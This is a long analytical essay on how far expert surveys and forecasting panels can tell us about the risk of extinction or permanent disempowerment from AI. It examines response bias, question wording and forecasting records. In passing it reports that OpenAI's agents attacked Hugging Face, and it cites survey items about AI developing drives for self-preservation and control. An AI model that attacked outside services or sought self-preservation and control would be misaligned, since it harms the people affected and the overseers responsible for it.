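People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link with overall concern was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The handful of safety researchers, who were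 both well informed and very worried, could alone have produced some of that correlation.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. A sceptic could reply that people who are already worried seek out books and papers about the danger, and learn the vocabulary there. A correlation between knowing the vocabulary and being worried would fit either explanation. People who can explain homeopathic dilution are probably likelier than average to believe in homeopathy, but that doesn't mean learning the term would convert doubters. People who understand how vaccines work, however, may trust them more for good reason.

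In one part of his survey, Field randomly assigned participants a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked for their opinions again. The answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they met the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

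Some respondents also accepted an idea close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field's sample was also small and partly self-selected, since people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Larger surveys of researchers solve the problem of sample size, but not necessarily that of self-selection.

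### Experts who chose the subject because they were worried

People who work full time on AI safety know the arguments best, and most of them took up the work because those arguments had convinced them. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so none of them shared LeCun's view, which is common enough among AI researchers.

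Selection can produce numbers like these without anyone being dishonest or even changing their mind. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If half of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 50 worried members and 9 unworried ones, with an average of about 26%. The calculation doesn't show who is right, and the 100 may have noticed something that the 900 missed.

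Philosophers face the same difficulty over whether God exists. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments better, but many of them were believers before they studied philosophy, so an agnostic can't adopt their view just because they are the experts.

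In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might learn about existential risk on a forum, get career advice from people who believe in it, and then enter her first paper for a prize judged by believers. AI safety does badly on a condition that *Who Speaks for Science?* (Allchin, 2021) takes from the historian Naomi Oreskes, that a community of experts should be diverse enough for its members to balance one another's biases.

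The field does better on tolerating dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then its largest funder, held an essay contest for arguments that might change its mind about AI. It gave several prizes to people who argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the funder thought, including Bates, for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Every new science also recruits, trains and rewards people who think its subject matters, so Ahmed and colleagues' description would fit a community that had found a real danger as well as one that had convinced itself of a false one.

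Selection affects sceptical experts too. Students who think AI may kill everyone have a good reason not to spend their careers making it more powerful, and researchers who find the idea silly are unlikely to spend years reading about it. Many people who build AI therefore formed their low estimates without studying the danger, and many safety researchers formed their high ones before studying it for long.

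## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveying researchers across the whole field partly avoids this problem, because most of them went into AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. It also reaches people who never sign letters or talk to reporters. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at roughly even. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. In a good survey, the organisers define the group before they know its members' views, and then write to all of them.

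### How AI Impacts runs its survey

Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first two rounds, her team wrote to people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. For the last two, they added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to find an email address for every author.

The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to open it. The team paid respondents $50 each and sent an advance notice and many reminders. They had asked volunteers to think aloud while taking the survey, to check whether people understood the questions as intended.

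Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, and nearly all get one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the general version, they estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version specifies the cause of that outcome as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year time limit to the general version. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers is almost certainly due to the wording.

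Every respondent also gets a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be. The worst option on the scale is "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)."

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 1,321 researchers with those of AI models. It reports that the researchers' median answer to the general question was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

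The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median is 5%, but the mean is

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 63) ÷ 5 = 16.2%

If the most worried of the five respondents had said 30% instead of 63%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would fall to 9.6%. The median therefore better describes a typical researcher. A listener who trusted every respondent equally would arrive at the mean, but she might have good reasons to trust some more than others.

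Grace's team ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, they sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania reports the same median, mean and number of answers.

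AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls the new round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

| Round | Respondents | Year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (long-run effects question) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
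| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is the survey's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Between 2023 and 2024, researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump like this because many people give round numbers, such as exactly 5% or exactly 10%. When slightly under half of a group says 10% or more, the median can easily be 5%, and it rises to 10% once a few more people give answers that high. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on which question they saw.

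The question covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of power that people might survive, and hardly any respondents were asked about extinction alone. News reports and campaigners still often report the result as half of AI researchers seeing a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. AI Impacts concedes that no one can tell how respondents divided their percentages between the two outcomes. Grace has some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because some people wrote in other disasters when they had the chance.

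Many of these researchers are also hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster than at present, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Only 9% chose "much slower", up from 5%. Amodei could therefore cite the survey to support his view that the danger is serious, but not to show that most of the field wanted to slow down in 2024.

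### How far the wording changes the answer

Survey answers can change with a question's wording even when its substance stays the same. The clearest example of this framing effect concerns dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024, their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2042. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their answer was 2098.

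An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task could do every job. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it came out 56 years later. According to Portfolio, Grace's team say they don't know why the gap is so wide, though differences in the definitions and the way they asked probably explain part of it. Perhaps people who read "every task" think about software, while those who read "every occupation" picture a plumber or a nurse. The gap was wider in earlier rounds. In 2023 it was 69 years, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

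The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, and an analyst fits a curve through them and then merges hundreds of these curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and explains that both steps require judgement. If someone's last point is a 50% chance by 2060, the choice of curve determines whether the remaining 50% falls soon after 2060 or is spread over centuries.

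Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, complained that the 2023 answers were nowhere near consistent with one another. He thought it made no sense for respondents to see only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after machines could do everything better. Some of the inconsistency might come from combining the answers of people who were each consistent. But that doesn't explain the dates given for HLMI and for automating all jobs. If every respondent had expected the automation of all jobs to come no later than HLMI, two large random groups of them would very probably have given dates in that order.

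The extinction questions have a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. In 2023 the median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general and 10% when it asked about an inability to control AI. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Many respondents appear to have made up a figure when they read the question.

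Grace regards the extinction result as robust because all versions of the question have had medians of 5% or 10%. The result does hold across these versions, but they are similar and all ask for a percentage. In a 2023 study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, some participants first read examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way.

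If the answer format had the same effect on AI researchers, it would account for most of the 5% figure. AI Impacts doubts that it did. Grace points out that someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. She also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the consequences of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. If thinking harder about rare events lowered people's estimates, she would expect their figures to be lower. These are good reasons to doubt that most respondents meant something tiny, but they are weaker evidence that a researcher who typed 5 could have told it apart from 2 or 10. Her team could test this by giving a random tenth of the next round's respondents the "1 in X" version of the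 question.

### The people who didn't answer

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell checked a claim that two campaigners had been repeating to audiences, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. She traced it to the 2022 round and found that only 162 people had answered the question, so "half of AI researchers" referred to 81 people.

Grace replied that 162 people answered because her team had shown the question to a random subset, not because the others had refused. This is a sound answer to the worry about sample size. For a share near 50%, a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the 1,489 answers pooled in 2024 have one of about 2.5. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the survey, and a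 further 5% of the least worried had skipped the question, the median answer would still have been 5%.

The same kind of worst-case reasoning gives a very different result for people who never responded. About 10% of the invited researchers took part in 2024, and about 51% of those gave a probability of at least 10%. They make up about 5% of everyone invited:

0.10 × 0.51 ≈ 5%

The true share is 5% if none of the 90% who didn't answer share their view, and 95% (5% + 90%) if all of them do. Without some assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey shows only that the share lies between those two figures.

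No one believes either extreme. What matters is whether worried people were more likely to answer, which would cause non-response bias, and by how much. A listener can correct for it by dividing the odds:

true odds = odds among respondents ÷ how many times likelier the worried were to answer

Among respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 34%. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 21%. They would have to be more than nine times as likely for the true share to fall below a tenth.

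Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), illustrates how such a bias could arise. He said he declined to take part because many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Grace knows of a few people like him. In 2024 she gave those who declined a link where they could explain why, and two of the twelve who used it objected to what they thought the research would lead to. Twelve people out of about 18,000 are far too few to show how common that motive is, and someone who says she is too busy might have found the time if the subject had worried her.

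Supporters of AI safety research may also be more eager to respond. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so dedicated safety researchers can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer was also 5%. People who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because they feared extinction.

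This is a strong answer to the charge that people already committed to warning about AI produced the 2023 median, but it makes the median less impressive as expert opinion. If people who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may have little to do with what they know about AI. The check also comes from a year when the overall median was 5%, so it doesn't explain the rise to 10%. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same period, and a sceptic could suspect that the remaining respondents were the more worried ones. The surveys show no sign of a steady link between response rate and median, though, since the rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023 and the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same.

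In 2022 Grace sent out invitations under different names, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and got about the same response with each, though she admits this wasn't a careful experiment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers answered at similar rates, but women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate. They expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but were only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia answered at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the overall result look slightly less alarming.

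Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to survey. Most respondents are academics, which is why Alexander could cite them as independent witnesses. If Coxon is right about what his former colleagues say in private, a survey that reached more of them would have found more concern.

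None of the differences Grace measured between men and women or between continents comes close to a factor of four, let alone nine. But the bias that matters is between people with different opinions about AI risk, and nobody can look up the opinions of people who didn't reply. A study of 199 surveys found that lists as long as hers typically get a response rate of around 10%, but that only shows that other surveys have the same problem. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the reluctant ones answer differently. Until someone does that, it seems reasonable to think that 51% is more likely too high than too low, and that the true share in 2024 was probably at least a quarter.

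### How 3% and 10% can both be true

Sceptics can cite a survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and released their findings in 2025. When asked an open question about their concerns, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main one.

AI Impacts criticizes this survey because O'Donovan's team got responses from only 4% of the people it contacted, doesn't seem to report any attempt to measure non-response bias, and chose whom to contact in a way that isn't transparent. If the people who didn't respond could have answered in any way, the true share naming existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. Grace also objects that the team apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Her own team excluded 23% of the responses it received in 2024, but with good reason, because it had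 invited those people by mistake.

Neither team is neutral about AI. AI Impacts publishes essays arguing that AI could doom humanity, and O'Donovan's co-authors include Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of extinction distracts regulators. These leanings might have influenced which questions the teams chose, but don't explain the difference between 3% and 10%, because O'Donovan's team asked which concern comes first, while Grace's asked how likely one particular outcome is.

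A survey could find a median probability of 10% that AI will permanently disempower humanity even if no respondent named this as their main concern. For example, 100 researchers might all give disempowerment a 10% chance but name online lies as their main concern, because they are nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with them.

Of the 2024 respondents to the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI helping people spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The respondents, whose median estimate of existential risk was 10%, would probably not have ranked that risk first among their concerns.

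*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar mismatch between answers to two questions. Experts rated the severity of risks in areas they knew about, then chose from a list of 24 risks the three that most concerned them for the next five years. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. The study suggests that experts may have been concerned about risks outside their own expertise, or about something the severity scale didn't capture.

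People also tend to answer an open-ended question with whatever comes to mind first. A researcher who sees deepfakes every week but rarely thinks about superintelligence will probably write down deepfakes, even if they would score superintelligence higher if asked about it.

The 3% figure is still a problem for people who warn about AI risk. Anyone who believed AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending human control of the world would have good reason to make it their top concern, since no amount of misinformation would be as bad. Some respondents may think the danger is decades away or expect other people to deal with it. Others may have answered 10% without taking it as seriously as the risk of a house fire. The UCL result suggests that existential risk was the main worry of very few AI researchers in 2024, which is a reason to doubt anyone who describes the whole field as terrified. It doesn't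 show that researchers thought the risk was negligible, because O'Donovan's team didn't ask how likely they thought it was.

### Two smaller polls

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. This figure reflects views on how AGI might be built, not on how dangerous it would be, though sceptics often cite it. Someone could think that AGI needs a new idea, expect that idea within ten years, and be very frightened of the result.

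The news site Cybernews asked a similar question in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% of Cybernews's respondents thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and another 22.3% thought AGI already existed. These results are weak evidence that researchers had become much more confident in current methods since the AAAI survey, because Cybernews used different wording, reached different people and had only 103 respondents. Researchers may still have become more confident, given the progress between the two surveys.

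With only 103 respondents, chance could have affected the poll's results considerably. In the poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even if the respondents were a perfectly random sample of researchers, the true figure for "very plausible" could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but a bare majority in a sample this small could come from a population in which most are opposed.

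The poll ran from 1 to 9 October, about a month after Coxon's resignation, when researchers had been reading about extinction for weeks. That could have changed their minds or just made worried people more likely to respond, and we can't tell which from 103 answers. People also use "very plausible" for different probabilities. A cautious engineer might use it for a 5% chance of disaster, while someone else might use it only for a chance above 50%. Nearly half the respondents, 48.5%, expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

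### Is the concern fringe, and is it correct?

Grace thinks researchers' guesses are worth hearing partly because they correct a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If nobody did, she argues, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. In 2024, about 760 of her respondents, all of whom had published at leading venues, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that count stands regardless of what other researchers thought. Non-response bias would have to be far larger than any difference in response Grace has found for fewer than one researcher in ten to hold this view. In Field's much smaller survey, most respondents also thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

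The same results also show no consensus among experts that the danger is large. Almost half of the 2024 respondents gave a figure below 10%, and the answers varied too widely to treat the median of 10% as the settled scientific view.

The surveys don't show whether the worried researchers are right, and the forecasts of dates give some reason to doubt how much any of them can foresee. In 2016 researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, and eight years later they thought it was 18 years away, so at least one of those forecasts was badly wrong. They may well have erred by expecting progress to be too slow, which would give sceptics little reassurance, but the error shows that publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone good at predicting where the field will go. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert can have a track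 record on AGI, because it has never arrived before. It also notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people would tend to expect powerful AI sooner, but it isn't obvious whether they would fear it more or less.

Better surveys could reduce bias, but their results would still be guesses. If all 19,874 people had answered in December 2024 and 51% had still said 10% or more, there would have been no non-response bias, but many of the guesses would have come from people who had hardly thought about the subject before being asked.

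## What forecasting panels show

Forecasting panels try to improve on such guesses by recruiting superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and giving them weeks or months to think. Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast, but some people trust them more than AI researchers on AI risk.

The case for forecasting panels rests largely on a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the tournament showed that keeping score can identify people who forecast substantially better than a baseline. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that experts often forecast poorly even in their own field. Someone can understand how a neural network learns without knowing how often the events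 she calls 5% likely happen. Grace's team says in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, as far as it knows, its respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting.

Doubters reply that superforecasters earned their reputation on a different kind of question. They are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), and they proved themselves on narrow questions with clear answers, most of which resolved within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events without precedent. Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, shares some of this doubt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), he, Karger and Atanasov argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and early signs of the long-run outcome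 are hard to find.

Superforecasters have no track record on unprecedented events, so it is reasonable to doubt their forecasts of them. But AI researchers have no such record either, so this doubt is no reason to trust their forecasts more. Superforecasters may at least have more practice at resisting vivid stories.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute put the two kinds of credential side by side in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so she may have swapped the two numbers.)

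Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and of experts, which the organisers later merged. Towards the end, teams read summaries of one another's arguments. There were 59 questions, and participants could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

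A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. This rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. The idea is that if participants expect each other to seek the truth, seeking it themselves is a good way to predict the others' answers. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who took part, worried in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the scoring method encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words.

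The tournament defined extinction as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
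| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it is 200 times as high, which suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could become dangerous. A survey after the tournament supports this. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and to 3% when they also looked ahead to 2200. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% and then 7%, so the gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to little more than twofold. These comparisons are rough, since only some participants replied and the survey's definition of extinction was less careful, but the superforecasters evidently didn't think the idea of a deadly AI was absurd.

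Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to do so. Those who gave high estimates replied that there were many possible weapons and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Citing the 0.38% as a reason to ignore AI risk therefore goes against the advice of the people who gave that estimate.

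### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. They also point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

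That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not anyone checks them.

The discussions may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. McCluskey thought that participants had spread themselves too thinly over the 59 questions and had little left to say after the first couple of weeks. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and couldn't get superforecasters who thought recent progress was hype to look closely at why he disagreed. Another participant, who was less worried about AI, complained in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. If both are right, the participants knew too little about AI for the tournament to compare forecasting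 skill with knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later held a smaller exercise on AI alone, in which the worried side put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical side put it at 0.12% (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

The experts were also an unusual group. The organisers recruited partly through a call for participants on an effective altruism forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it takes existential risk seriously. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is the median forecast of just 29 people, many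 of whom may have joined because they were already worried.

Selection also affects the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle, and Hadshar says many of them have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. The best scorers among the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at only 0.24%, but there were only five of them, too few to conclude much from that figure.

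Some good forecasters also disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, and the forecasting site Metaculus gave higher estimates of AI risk. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and understood it better than the superforecasters, but also warned that the two groups' forecasts are hard to compare directly.

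In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander asked whether he had to adopt the panel's view. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He didn't think the participants were stupid, because both groups gave sensible answers wherever there was good historical data, and he thought the prizes were too small to explain such low estimates. But McCluskey's account of the arguments made him less willing to defer, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He jokingly added that he was following the example of the panel's members, who had refused to defer to one another.

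### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By the middle of 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 forecasts it had asked for. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The institute looked at three benchmarks (MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

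| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, the odds that the experts understood AI progress better would rise by a factor of about

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But the four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that explains most of what happened on all four tests. The true factor is therefore probably much closer to the 2 to 4 that a single result would give.

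Experts were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. It is therefore unclear how much of the AI experts' success came from insight and how much from luck, since enthusiasm for their own subject could also have led them to predict fast progress.

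Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

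The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters share a particular view of the long run, but they don't seem to. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't support the sceptical claim that the best forecasters aren't worried about AI, or the opposing claim that the people who foresaw recent progress are the ones who are frightened.

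The test was unlikely to find a link between forecasting skill and views on existential risk, because participants who were very worried about AI and those who weren't had made similar short-range forecasts. Luck also matters a lot with only thirty-eight questions, many of them about hydrogen or nuclear weapons. The lack of a link therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk.

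The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't show that their 0.38% was far too low. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median rose only to 1%, so correcting them on the speed of progress wouldn't by itself bring them to the experts' view. According to Alexander, the institute called back a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most didn't want to change their forecasts.

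More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions about once a month. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Many of these experts have no particular connection with existential risk, so the panel avoids one of the tournament's main weaknesses.

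The panel's median forecasts hide a great deal of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the early forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would, by 2100, directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains only a capable assistant, and 10% if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's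 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. With no assumption about progress, the experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 2.4%, Insider.gr reports.

These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, not of extinction. Such a catastrophe today would kill more than 800 million people, which would be unprecedented in such a short time, but more than seven billion could survive. In 2022 the AI experts thought a catastrophe on this scale was four times as likely as extinction. If that ratio held for the new panel, its 5% would imply an extinction risk of a little over 1%, but nobody knows whether it does. The question also leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people.

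The superforecasters' estimate had barely moved since 2022, when it was 2.13%. The experts' estimate had fallen from 12% to 5%, even though AI had advanced much faster than most of them expected. The institute had asked different and far more varied experts, and the wording wasn't identical, so the drop probably doesn't mean that experts in general became less worried. Much of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters may therefore have come from the choice of experts that year.

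The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

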